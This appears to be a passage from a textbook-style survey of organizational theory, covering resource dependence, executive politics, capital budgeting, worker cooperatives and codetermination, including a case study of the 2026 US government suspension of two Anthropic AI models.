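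When firm B has the upper hand over its supplier, firm A, it can demand a low price. Suppose this costs A 3 a year. A would gain 3 from a merger that ended the practice, but B's owners would lose 3 and want at least that much in compensation. No gain would be left to share, so B should be less willing to merge than A. Now suppose the firms depend heavily on each other, and each spends 2 a year on spare stock and backup suppliers in case the relationship breaks down. A merger would save 4, which they could divide so that both are better off. Gulati and Sytch (2007) argue that one-sided and joint dependence both give the weaker firm a reason to merge, but joint dependence makes it better able to overcome the stronger firm's objections.

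Casciaro and Piskorski tested this on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. They measured how much each pair of industries bought from and sold to each other, giving more weight to trade with industries that a few large firms dominated. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. My arithmetic above would explain why imbalance doesn't make mergers more likely, but not why it makes them less likely. The stronger firm may demand more than the weaker one can raise, or its managers may like being in charge. The measurements are also of industries, so they may be wrong for a firm with unusual suppliers or customers.

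Piskorski and Casciaro predicted that a more powerful party can end up worse off than an equal one. They argue that when two parties depend heavily on each other, an imbalance of power leads to disputes about fairness, and they trade less. Suppose equal partners would split a gain of 100 evenly. If one can claim 70 percent, but resentment reduces the total to 60, that partner gets 42 instead of 50. Profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported their prediction.

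In 2013 Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens studied the other countermoves in a meta-analysis, which estimates an average effect from the results of many earlier studies. Firms that depended more on others formed more alliances and joint ventures, shared more directors with other firms, brought more activities in-house and made more mergers. These arrangements also tended to increase the firms' autonomy and their standing with outsiders. This is good evidence that the pattern is general, but many of the original studies measured dependence in similar ways, and averaging their results cannot correct a weakness they share.

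### Measuring dependence separately from its effects

The account of dependence can become circular in the same way as the account of inducements. Casciaro and Piskorski complained that the theory had become "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research". *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites a similar complaint from Pfeffer's own introduction to the 2003 edition.

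Measuring dependence in advance avoids circular reasoning, but the usual measures are rough. Judged by sales alone, two contractors that each sell 40 percent of their output to the government are equally dependent on it. But one may make trucks that builders would also buy, while the other makes submarine parts that have no other buyer. The parts maker seems more dependent. If nobody else can make the parts, however, the navy also depends on the parts maker, which may be able to refuse demands that the truck maker has to accept.

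The most dependent firms may also do what outsiders want before anybody asks. Seagate's customers never had to threaten it, so a researcher who counted threats and concessions would find few of either and might conclude that its customers had little influence. Comparing more and less dependent firms, as Salancik did, can reveal this kind of influence, as long as the firms do not differ in other ways that affect their behavior.

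Governments raise a further difficulty because they can both buy from a firm and order it to do things. A firm may yield to keep the government as a customer, or because refusing would be a crime. Legal permission to operate can be called a resource, and Pfeffer and Salancik did discuss regulation at length. But if every law creates a resource, every case of obedience confirms the theory. It is more useful to ask whether a less dependent firm would have acted differently.

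### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

Anthropic, an American company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

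On June 12 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requiring the company to get a license before giving the models to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in Newstimes, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). According to Reuters (2026), he said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models.

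The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, which was backed by criminal penalties. The company could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company was complying with a "legal directive" but disputes the reason for it, arguing that other public models could find the same software flaws.

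Legal compulsion is enough to explain this first step. A company that sold nothing to the government and had plenty of other products would have faced the same penalties and probably done the same. The legal basis was doubtful, but a company with 90 minutes to decide can't wait for a court to rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that its published opinions had held that remote access to software was not an export.

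In an earlier dispute, the government's main leverage over Anthropic was its business as a customer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic kept its position and sued. It largely won in a federal district court in August, then lost before a divided appeals panel in September.

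The refusal put Anthropic's revenue at risk. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned of possible "material revenue losses". The Pentagon also had alternatives, and by June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other companies' models, according to Fortune (2026). Pfeffer and Salancik could explain the refusal by saying that the government's business mattered less to Anthropic than its other commitments did. Testing this explanation would require figures from the company's accounts.

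Dependence better explains what happened after June 12. All three conditions were present. Fable and Mythos were Anthropic's most capable products, and the company could not easily do without them for long. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by October the company had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion on hand. But its customers "can walk at any time", according to the title of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The Commerce Department had wide discretion. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). No one else could grant the license.

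Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It accepted that the filter would also block more harmless requests. It promised to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward common industry standards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day.

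In Cyert and March's terms, these promises are policy commitments, and the government obtained them from a company it does not own. The June 12 letter required only that Anthropic apply for licenses. Dependence may explain only part of what the company offered. Anthropic might have made some of the same promises without the order, since it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process.

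The government needed something from Anthropic too. Its first concession, on June 26, let selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again, although Mythos had weaker safeguards than Fable, whose users had to wait. Officials may have given priority to the model that the country's defenders needed. A simpler explanation also fits: a short list of known organizations posed less risk of passing the model to a foreign army.

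Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and not to Amodei, whom the administration had criticized. The law firm Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides had bypassed Amodei in their negotiations. The only evidence is the letter's addressee, but if that reading is right, Anthropic responded to an outsider's hostility by having someone else represent it, which is a milder version of replacing the chief executive.

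Lutnick kept the right to impose the controls again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no right of appeal, so Anthropic has to consider how the department is likely to react to each new release. Other companies have reason to do the same. On June 26 OpenAI, which had received no such order, released its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of customers because the government had asked it to. It called this a short-term step toward making the models widely available. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in an evening, though it may also have shared the government's worries about security.

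## Politics observed inside firms' decisions

Researchers can watch the members of a firm's coalition bargain by following one decision from first proposal to final approval. Cyert and his colleagues at Carnegie began doing this in the 1950s, when companies were deciding whether to use electronic computers for office work. Cyert, Simon and Donald Trow described one such case in "Observation of a Business Decision" (1956). The company's managers started without the clear problem and list of options that textbooks assume, and they spent much of their time working out what they needed, whom to ask for advice and what the machines could do.

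In 1958 Cyert, March and William Dill described four decisions, including the replacement of old equipment and the choice of a consulting firm. They found that people's forecasts of costs and savings depended partly on their hopes and on what their departments needed to win the argument. This would be expected if members bargain with information, but people can also slant a forecast without wanting anything for themselves. In an experiment that Cyert, March and William Starbuck published in 1961, students had to combine two estimates into one. They chose higher figures when they thought of the numbers as costs than when they thought of the same numbers as sales. The students had no real department to defend, and overstating costs and understating sales are both cautious mistakes.

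Andrew Pettigrew's *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making* (1973) follows a British retail firm's computer purchases. Pettigrew spent enough time inside the firm to compare what its technical staff knew with what its directors heard. The head of management services passed information from the technical staff to the board. What he passed on favored the manufacturer he preferred, and the board chose that manufacturer. The directors depended on him because they could not judge the machines themselves, so the case fits the theory that people gain power by handling an uncertainty that nobody else can handle.

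David Hickson, who had helped to develop that theory, then led a group at the University of Bradford that studied 150 major decisions in 30 British organizations. Their book *Top Decisions* (1986) describes some decisions that moved steadily through committees, others that stayed within narrow and familiar channels, and others that drifted through delays and informal haggling. Decisions on complicated and contentious subjects were the most likely to drift. *Political behavior does not (always) undermine strategic decision making* cites the Bradford work on another danger, that managers absorbed in politics may neglect outside conditions that affect whether a decision can succeed. The Bradford group compared far more decisions than Pettigrew did, but it relied on executives' memories for most of them.

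### Concentrated power in eight computer companies

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, compared eight young microcomputer companies near San Francisco. In 1984 and 1985 they interviewed all 52 top executives and asked each to recount the history of one major decision. The executives also rated one another's influence from 0 to 10 and scored how often they formed alliances with each colleague to push a proposal through.

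Eisenhardt and Bourgeois defined politics as the often covert tactics that executives used to gain influence, such as withholding information, controlling the agenda and lobbying in private. They did not count open argument in meetings. The table gives their main results, and the company names are invented. The "power gap" is the difference between the chief executive's influence score and that of the next most powerful person.

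| Company | Power gap | Alliance score | Executives in stable coalitions | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 5.2 | 100% | Sales flat |
| Alpha | 3.8 | 4.5 | 80% | Sales down slightly, profit up |
| Cowboy | 3.1 | 5.2 | 85% | Closed |
| Neutron | 2.3 | 4.9 | 30% | Bankrupt |
| Omicron | 1.2 | 3.8 | 33% | Sales up 50% |
| Promise | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0% | Sales up 500%, still losing money |
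| Forefront | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0% | Sold shares to the public |
| Zap | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0% | Sales up 50%, sold shares to the public |

Of the eight companies, the four with the largest power gaps also had the four highest alliance scores. If power gaps and alliance scores were unrelated, this would happen by chance once in 70 times. But Eisenhardt and Bourgeois formed their theory from these same companies, so the match is weaker evidence than those odds suggest. Forefront's alliance score is also almost the same as Alpha's, and the two companies differ more clearly in the interviews.

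At a firm called First, the chairman wanted to change the company's name, and every vice president opposed it. They thought he had dropped the idea, but he kept considering it privately for over a year and raised it again only three weeks before he decided. Several vice presidents had already begun to hold what they called "outlaw staff meetings" without him. The heads of marketing and finance each lobbied the president, who ranked just below the chairman, but they never joined forces because, the head of finance explained, they usually disagreed. Each turned to his usual ally, who was too busy to help.

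The executives at First, Alpha and Cowboy kept the same one or two allies whatever the issue, whereas people in the coalitions March described trade support according to what they want on each issue. The executives usually chose allies who were close to them in age, had neighboring offices or had worked with them before. Executives at Zap and Forefront had similar ties but did not form lasting coalitions. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois thought that people under stress turned to familiar colleagues because they had no time to find out what everyone else wanted.

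March had traced politics to conflict, but Zap's executives disagreed more than those of any other company in the study and used few political tactics. Their biggest decision was whether to raise money by selling shares to the public or by forming an alliance with another company. They argued about it in open meetings, and the chief executive chose the alliance. The head of manufacturing, who would have made a lot of money from a share sale, said he was satisfied just to have raised the issue. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois concluded that conflict leads to politics only where one person holds most of the power. In an earlier study of four such companies, Bourgeois and Eisenhardt found that the successful ones combined a powerful chief executive with a powerful top team. The trouble therefore seems to come from the gap in power between the chief executive and the team rather than from the chief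 executive's strength.

Politics may have damaged these companies by using up time. The head of marketing at First was busy arranging for consultants to change the chairman's mind while the company's distributors were starting a price war. But failure can also cause politics. Neutron was already weak when it hired a president to take charge, and he then concentrated power in himself. At Omicron, by contrast, a new chief executive shared power, the executives then reported less politics, and sales recovered only after that. This is the study's best evidence that politics affects results, but it comes from one company, whose new chief executive may have improved many other things.

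### Do political decisions turn out worse?

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter*, looked for the same effect in a larger sample of 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They studied how managers had made each decision and then how far it had achieved its aims. Decisions were less effective when managers used power or pushed hidden agendas, and more effective when they gathered and analyzed information. They controlled for how favorable the company's environment was and how well it carried out the decision.

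Following decisions over time helps guard against managers remembering more scheming after a project has failed, but it doesn't address the possibility that some decisions are both more contentious and more likely to fail. For example, a proposal to close a factory may lead managers to pursue hidden agendas because the company is already in difficulty, and the measure of favorable surroundings may capture only part of that difficulty.

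Whether a decision succeeded also depends on whose aims it is judged by. The earlier promise to keep an old plant open could be called a failure if judged only by its official aim, perhaps steady output, even though it left the company with a larger surplus. Dean and Sharfman's finding is therefore good evidence that covert tactics make a decision less likely to achieve its stated aims, but weaker evidence that the company would have done better without the bargain.

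### Following the money

Budgets are more solid evidence than managers' recollections. In the 1974 study mentioned earlier, Pfeffer and Salancik measured the power of a university's departments by interviewing department heads and, separately, by counting each department's seats on major committees. The two measures agreed fairly well. Powerful departments received a larger share of the budget even after the researchers adjusted for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Their budgets also followed workload and student demand less closely over time.

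The departments with the most power also brought in the most outside money. A university may have good reason to give such departments more than their teaching load would justify, since their grants help pay for everyone else. The study shows that power and budgets went together, but it does not settle whether the university was wasting money through favoritism.

*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses internal accounts from a conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 business units to compare each unit's planned and actual investment from 2002 to 2006. It estimates the power of the units' 43 managers from their careers and from what they had in common with the chief executive, such as a language or a university. The researchers also surveyed the managers about matters such as whether they had lunch with their division's head, but fewer than half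 replied.

Power had no detectable effect on the planned budgets. Headquarters required standard forms, detailed plans and two rounds of negotiation, and the plans mostly followed the units' prospects. But nearly all the managers asked for more than they needed, and units invested less than planned over 80% of the time. These unused allowances are a form of the slack that Cyert and March described.

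The padding became useful when headquarters sold shares it held in other companies. These sales brought in an average of €938 million in each of six quarters, which the budgets had not allowed for. In an ordinary quarter, a unit with €1 billion in assets invested about €10 million, or 1 percent. After an average windfall, it would invest €10.2 million if its manager ranked at the 25th percentile for career connections and €13.9 million if its manager ranked at the 75th. Managers told Glaser and his colleagues that headquarters approved projects more easily when it had plenty of cash, and that any unit could spend the windfall if the others didn't.

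Cyert and March would have expected something like this, since no earlier bargain covers a windfall. Yet Hills and Mahoney (1978), in *University Budgets and Organizational Decision Making*, found that coalitions were easiest to detect in a university's budget when resources were scarce. A shortage may have a similar effect to a windfall because cuts also force people to reopen terms they had treated as settled. The two organizations differ in too many ways to confirm this, but it explains the results better than a rule that politics increases with wealth or with poverty.

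### Friends of the chief executive

In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) studied the large American companies in the S&P 500. They recorded whether each division's manager had a connection with the chief executive through a university, a previous employer or a nonprofit organization. Connected managers received 9.2 percent more capital, or about $5.3 million a year, after the study adjusted for the division's size, performance and apparent opportunities. Formal influence, such as seniority or a seat on the board, had no significant effect.

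Duchin and Sosyura tested whether connected managers get more investment because they are better managers or because they run the divisions that need it most. They looked at companies that changed their chief executive but kept the same manager in the same division. The division's investment rose if the manager had closer ties to the new chief executive than to the old one, and fell if the ties were weaker. The manager's ability is unlikely to have changed at that moment. Connected managers also tended to be appointed to divisions that already received more capital, but this accounted for only about a third of their advantage.

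The extra money could be a favor, or the chief executive could be investing more because he trusts what a friend tells him. Investment should respond less to a division's opportunities if the money is a favor, because the friend gets it either way, and more if the chief executive has better information. Duchin and Sosyura estimated a division's opportunities from how highly the stock market valued specialist companies in the same industry.

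Duchin and Sosyura found both patterns. Where shareholders had weak control over managers, connections were associated with investment that followed opportunities less closely and with lower company value. Where outsiders found the company hard to assess, connections were associated with better investment and higher value. The second result needs some caution because they measured this difficulty by how far outside analysts missed or disagreed about a company's earnings, and a chief executive can understand a company well even when analysts don't.

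Gaspar and Massa (2011), in *Role of Commonality Between CEO and Divisional Managers in Internal Capital Markets*, also found that managers with ties to the CEO received more investment, and that a company was worth more when these managers ran the divisions with the best opportunities. Jandik and Salikhova (2025), in *Social Connections and Capital Allocation in Multidivisional Firms*, studied ties among division managers and found that divisions with better-connected managers invested more in line with their growth opportunities. One would expect the opposite if these managers mainly used their ties to trade support for one another's projects.

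Connections affect careers too. At public companies between 2000 and 2015, division managers with ties to the chief executive were over 40 percent less likely to leave in what looked like a forced departure. *Protecting Your Friends* notes that chief executives may judge their friends too kindly or may work better with them. The link is strong enough that at least one of these explanations is very likely right, but it doesn't show which.

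### Bargaining, honest disagreement or good judgment

A budget that favors a powerful manager may come from a bargain between people who want different things, an honest disagreement about the facts, or a sensible decision to invest where the money will do most good. All three can produce heated meetings and unequal budgets, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

Honest disagreement is more common than a political theory might suggest. *Intraorganizational Decision Processes Influencing the EDP Staff Budget* reports a field study of how managers set the salary budget of a data-processing department. The managers bargained less than expected, and the "politics" seemed to arise because they had different ideas about what their superiors wanted. The Carnegie experiment with costs and sales also suggests that people can disagree because of their jobs, even without rival interests.

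People who disagree only about facts have less reason to hide what they know. The secrecy at First and Alpha, and the selective reports in Pettigrew's retail firm, therefore count against this explanation. They don't rule it out, since the retail firm's head of management services may have sincerely believed that his favorite manufacturer was best and feared that the board would misunderstand a balanced report. Secrecy can also create disputes between people who agree. At Alpha, the heads of research and sales both opposed a plan to build an IBM-compatible computer, but they were rivals who seldom talked, and the head of research thought the head of sales supported it.

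Glaser and his colleagues found no sign that powerful managers' units grew faster, and their results held when they controlled for elite degrees and outside directorships, which are rough measures of ability. The published version of their study, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that powerful managers invested too much after windfalls and that their units later had lower performance and productivity. This is the strongest evidence in the section against the view that the company allocated money efficiently. It comes from one conglomerate, though, and the S&P 500 results suggest that connections help some companies invest well.

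The evidence for bargaining is also better on budgets than on goals. Managers clearly try to get more capital for their own units, and some succeed for reasons unrelated to the units' prospects. Cyert and March further claimed that members' demands become commitments about what the company will do. The large studies measure investment, which is easy to count, and seldom record whether the company had to promise something about its products or plants to win a manager's support. In *Managerial Political Power*, Keum similarly complains that research on politics and capital allocation has looked only at financial resources.

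### Why politics does better in a simulation

The field studies mostly found that politics does harm. But in Levinthal and Pham's simulation, a political company adapts to a changing market better than one with a well-meaning leader, as long as its divisions' interests don't conflict too sharply. From this result, one might have expected politics to help in the microcomputer industry, which was changing very fast.

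The difference arises partly because the researchers meant different things by politics. In the simulation, no division hides a forecast, and voting takes no time away from other work. But Eisenhardt and Bourgeois defined politics by tactics that conceal information and take time from other work. By March's broader definition, the open arguments at Zap were also political, because executives with different preferences were trying to influence a joint decision.

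The simulation also relies on power moving to a growing division. That could not easily happen at First or Alpha, where one person made the decisions and the vice presidents kept the same allies whatever the issue. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois thought these fixed alliances weakened the argument that politics helps companies adapt. In the conglomerate, too, a manager's power came partly from long service and from resembling the chief executive, neither of which increases when a unit's market grows.

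The two results are compatible because Levinthal and Pham compared politics with a single decision maker, while Eisenhardt and Bourgeois compared it with a team that shared power and argued openly. In the simulation, as in the microcomputer companies, leaving strategy to one person worked badly when the market was changing and interests were not too far apart. Zap's executives had nearly equal influence and knew what their colleagues wanted, so the company could respond to a new argument without anyone first having to win a power struggle.

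## Who holds the votes in worker-owned and codetermined firms

Shareholders held the final votes at most of the companies described so far, even where managers, customers or officials had more say over particular decisions. In a labor-managed firm, the workers hold the final control rights, usually with one vote each, and elect the directors. Codetermination gives employees less control, through a legal right to elect some of a company's board members. Economists can compare such firms with ordinary ones to find out how much a firm's goals depend on who can outvote whom.

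### A firm that maximizes income per member

The standard model of a labor-managed firm comes from Benjamin Ward's *The Firm in Illyria*, an article that first appeared in 1958. Ward had Yugoslavia in mind, where the state owned the factories and elected workers' councils had a formal role in running them. He assumed that the members share equally whatever is left after the firm has paid its other costs, and that they choose the number of members that makes each share as large as possible. If L members produce Q(L), which sells at a price p, and the firm has a fixed cost F, income per member is

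(pQ(L) − F) / L.

Another member raises this average only by bringing in more than the average, just as a new student raises a class's average mark only by scoring above it. The members therefore stop admitting people when

pQ′(L) = (pQ(L) − F) / L,

where Q′(L) is the extra output from one more worker. A profit maximizer that can hire at a wage w keeps hiring until pQ′(L) = w.

Suppose output is 10√L, the fixed cost is 100 and workers can earn 1 elsewhere. Then Q′(L) is 5/√L. The profit maximizer's condition is 5p/√L = 1, so it employs 25p² people. The labor-managed firm's condition is 5p/√L = 10p/√L − 100/L, which simplifies to √L = 20/p, so it has 400/p² members. The table compares the two firms at prices of 2 and 2.5.

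| | Price 2 | Price 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer: workers | 100 | 156 |
| Profit maximizer: output | 100 | 125 |
| Profit maximizer: pay per worker | 1 | 1 |
| Profit maximizer: profit | 0 | 56 |
| Labor-managed firm: members | 100 | 64 |
| Labor-managed firm: output | 100 | 80 |
| Labor-managed firm: income per member | 1 | 1.56 |

At a price of 2 there is no profit to share, so members of the worker-owned firm earn the outside wage of 1, and the firm employs as many people as an owner-run firm would. When the price rises to 2.5, 100 members would earn 1.5 each, but the last of them brings in only 1.25, so the others would earn more without him. An owner who pays him 1 wants to keep him and hire more.

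Fixed costs also affect the two firms differently. If the fixed cost rises to 125 while the price is 2.5, the labor-managed firm's best size rises back to 100, because a larger membership spreads the cost over more people. The profit maximizer still employs 156, because the extra 25 reduces its profit by the same amount at any size.

If real firms behaved like this, an economy of labor-managed firms would produce less of a good when demand for it rose. The result depends on members caring only about income and being willing to dismiss one another.

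### Why members rarely vote one another out

In the example, income rises from 1.5 to 1.5625 for the 64 members who stay and falls from 1.5 to the outside wage of 1 for the 36 who leave. The stayers gain 4 in total and the leavers lose 18, so the stayers could not afford to pay the others to go. If nobody knows in advance who will have to leave, each member has a 64 percent chance of 1.5625 and a 36 percent chance of 1, which averages 1.36. That is less than the 1.5 each member expects if everyone stays, so members should vote against the cut.

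The 64 longest-serving members could still outvote the rest if everyone knew that the newest would be dismissed. But they would be dismissing a third of their colleagues for a 4 percent raise, and if the price rose to 3, the best size would fall to 44 and some of the 64 would be dismissed too.

Hiring outsiders is a better option for the members. If the 100 members take on 56 employees at a wage of 1, each member earns 1.5625, the same as the stayers would have earned by expelling 36 people. The members may then replace retiring colleagues with employees, because with 64 members and 92 employees, each member would earn 1.88. Economists call this gradual change from a cooperative into an ordinary employer "degeneration".

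Firms can also usually vary inputs other than labor. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, point out that the model no longer clearly predicts a cut in membership once output depends on other inputs. A sawmill that buys more logs when the price of boards rises may have useful work for another member.

A milder prediction survives these objections. Members will be slower than an owner to hire in good times, and a change in price will mostly affect their earnings.

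### How cooperatives respond to prices

The plywood mills of the American Pacific Northwest offer the most direct test, because worker-owned mills competed there with conventional ones and each mill was too small to affect the price of plywood or logs. Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, assembled data on 41 mills in Washington State for even-numbered years from 1968 to 1986. Eleven were cooperatives, 21 were unionized conventional mills and nine were non-union conventional mills. They compared each mill with its own average to estimate how each kind of mill responded to changes in the price of plywood. The table shows the estimated response to a 10 percent rise in that price.

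| Mill | Hourly pay | Jobs | Hours per worker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +9.4% | +0.3% | −0.1% | +9.1% |
| Union | +1.9% | +7.0% | +3.7% | +18.2% |
| Non-union | −0.2% | +6.1% | +7.3% | +15.1% |

The cooperatives passed almost the whole price change on to their members and kept nearly the same number of people, working the same hours, while the conventional mills hired. The non-union figures are imprecise because they come from only nine mills, but the contrast between cooperatives and union mills is well beyond what chance would explain. The cooperatives did not behave like those in Ward's model. In the invented example, a 10 percent rise in price would cut membership by 17 percent, whereas the plywood data are consistent with a change in jobs of at most about 3 percent either way, and output went up.

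Pencavel and his colleagues found a similar pattern in Italy, where cooperatives were much more common. They matched company accounts with social security records for 1982 to 1994, which gave them about 2,000 observations of cooperatives and more than 150,000 of conventional firms. When a firm's sales rose 10 percent above their trend, pay rose about 1 percent in cooperatives and between 0.3 and 0.5 percent in conventional firms. Employment rose about 2.5 percent in cooperatives and almost 4 percent in conventional firms.

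Sales are a weaker test of Ward's model than prices. The cooperative in his example takes in 200 at either price, so its sales would not have shown the price change. A firm's sales also rise when it takes on more people for some other reason. The difference between the two kinds of firm is still informative, because these problems affect both. Pencavel and his colleagues also tested Ward's prediction that members want more colleagues when fixed costs are high, and found practically no effect on employment. They used payments on long-term debt to measure fixed costs, which they concede may be a poor measure.

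*New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives* (Burdin and Dean, 2009) used records of every registered cooperative in Uruguay and its conventional counterparts from April 1996 to December 2005, a period that included a severe economic crisis. It distinguished members from hired workers, and its results broadly agreed with those from Italy and the plywood mills. *Workplace democracy and job flows* (Alves, Burdin and Dean) extended the data to 2009 and found that cooperatives had much steadier employment overall, but that hired workers came and went quickly while members hardly moved. The members therefore protected their own jobs partly by adjusting the number of hired workers, who had no vote. This matches the arrangement with outsiders in the example, but the finding does not show that the cooperatives were replacing members with employees over time.

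Conventional firms could also cut pay instead of jobs when sales fall, and their workers might prefer it. Magne and Pérotin (2026), in *When workers get to choose*, suggest that workers refuse because they cannot tell whether the firm really needs the cut, since the owner gains from it either way. Members of a cooperative can see the accounts, and they get the money back if the bad news turns out to be wrong. In French data, Magne and Pérotin found steadier jobs and more variable pay in cooperatives than in conventional firms facing the same change in demand. The extra security went mainly to men and to people in low-skill jobs, which suggests that equal votes do not protect everyone equally.

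Wage agreements explain part of the Italian result. Unions and employers set minimum pay for whole industries, but during the years studied the law did not require cooperatives to follow these agreements, so conventional firms were less free to let pay fall. These agreements cannot explain the plywood result, because even non-union mills changed jobs and hours rather than pay.

### Lower pay, flatter pay

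Pencavel and his colleagues followed Italian workers who moved between cooperatives and conventional firms and found that the same worker earned about 14 percent less in a cooperative, even counting shared profits. According to Ward's model, members should earn at least as much as they could elsewhere. Members may accept lower pay in return for safer jobs or a say in how the firm runs, both of which are inducements in Barnard and Simon's sense. Some observers had suggested that Italian cooperatives try to employ as many people as they can at the going wage. If so, they should have employed fewer people when wages rose, but they did not.

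Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, studied Italian workers who bought their employer and turned it into a cooperative, usually because it was in financial trouble. Benveniste compared these companies with similar ones that restructured in the same year but stayed in investors' hands. After a buyout, weekly base pay was about 9 percent lower. Including members' share of the profits, total pay was 2.4 percent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The two Italian studies are hard to reconcile on total pay. They cover different years and firms, and since 1998 most of the rules in industry wage agreements have applied to cooperatives too.

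Pay also became more equal. Wages near the top (the 90th percentile) fell by 12.7 percent, those in the middle by 5.5 percent and those near the bottom (the 10th percentile) by 3.5 percent. Pay gaps narrowed in the same way among people who worked for the company both before and after the buyout, so the departure of well-paid staff does not explain the change. The companies were 30.5 percent more likely than the comparison firms to have no separate layer of managers.

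Majority voting gives one reason to expect narrower pay differences in worker-owned firms. Suppose five members earn 10, 12, 14, 22 and 42. The average is 20, so if they voted to split the total equally, three would gain and two would lose. But the member earning 42 can leave, which limits how far the majority can cut her pay. If she has an offer of 30 elsewhere and the others need her, they have to pay her at least 30.

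Benveniste found no sign that the buyouts damaged productivity. Value added per worker was 14 percent higher and assets per worker 21 percent lower, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a large effect in either direction. Employment dropped by 36 percent in the first year and then recovered. Benveniste attributes the drop to people who chose not to join, since joining could mean putting their unemployment benefits into the new company.

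### Hansmann on owners with the same interests

Cooperatives may perform as well as other firms and protect jobs better, but they are uncommon. Even in Italy, they employed only about 4 percent of workers in 1996. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's explanation, in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), is that control tends to go to whichever group can hold it at the lowest cost, counting both what the group would lose by dealing with the firm as an outsider and what it costs the group to be the owner. His *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) lists bearing risk, supervising managers and making decisions collectively among the costs of ownership.

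The last of these costs depends on how much the owners differ. Suppose a company has two factories and enough money to modernize one. Investors who own both need only ask which investment would be worth more. If the workers own the company, those at each factory want the new machines, because the decision may determine whose jobs last. They may spend months lobbying, or split the money so that neither factory gets what it needs. Investors disagree about other things, but their dealings with the firm are mainly financial, and most of them want a higher return.

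Hansmann (1998) concludes in *Employee Ownership Of Firms* that employee ownership is fairly efficient in many settings as long as control belongs to a group of employees with very similar interests. The professions fit this pattern. In a law firm, for example, the partners do much the same work, and secretaries and junior lawyers have no votes. The plywood cooperatives fit it too. Craig and Pencavel (1995) report that nearly all their owners worked in the mill and most workers were owners. Members received the same hourly pay whatever their job, and they sometimes rotated jobs.

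Equal pay may be a result of shared control, though, as well as a condition for it. Members who split everything equally have one less thing to fight over, but workers in the Italian buyouts also moved toward equality once they had the votes. So if surviving cooperatives have similar members, that similarity may have made cooperation possible or may have resulted from it.

Cooperatives are also less confined to small, simple firms than the theory might suggest. In 1982 Italian data on banks' larger and more creditworthy borrowers, the median cooperative had 256 workers and the median conventional firm had 103. A shortage of capital could explain the rarity of cooperatives equally well. Outside investors can't hold more than a third of the votes in an Italian worker cooperative, and the law limits the dividends on their shares, so they have little reason to invest in one even if its members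 get along well.

Hansmann's argument implies that mixed control should be worse than control by either side alone. The economics blog antidismal (2018) applies this argument to codetermination, which puts people with different interests on one board. Cyert and March would reply that a firm has to satisfy people with different interests whether or not they sit on its board. The useful question is whether their disagreements are harder to settle in the boardroom than outside it.

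### What seats on the board change

German law requires companies with 500 to 2,000 employees to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. Companies with more than 2,000 employees have to give workers half, but shareholders keep the deciding vote in a tie. Until 1994, smaller stock corporations also had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform that year abolished the rule for those incorporated after August 10 but kept it for older ones, so otherwise similar companies ended up with different boards depending on when they incorporated.

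In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared wages in companies on either side of the date, and checked the difference against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. Worker seats had no detectable effect on pay or pay inequality. The estimates ruled out a wage gain of more than about 4 percent, whereas American union members typically earn 10 to 20 percent more than similar non-members. Companies with worker directors also did not share more of their profits with staff.

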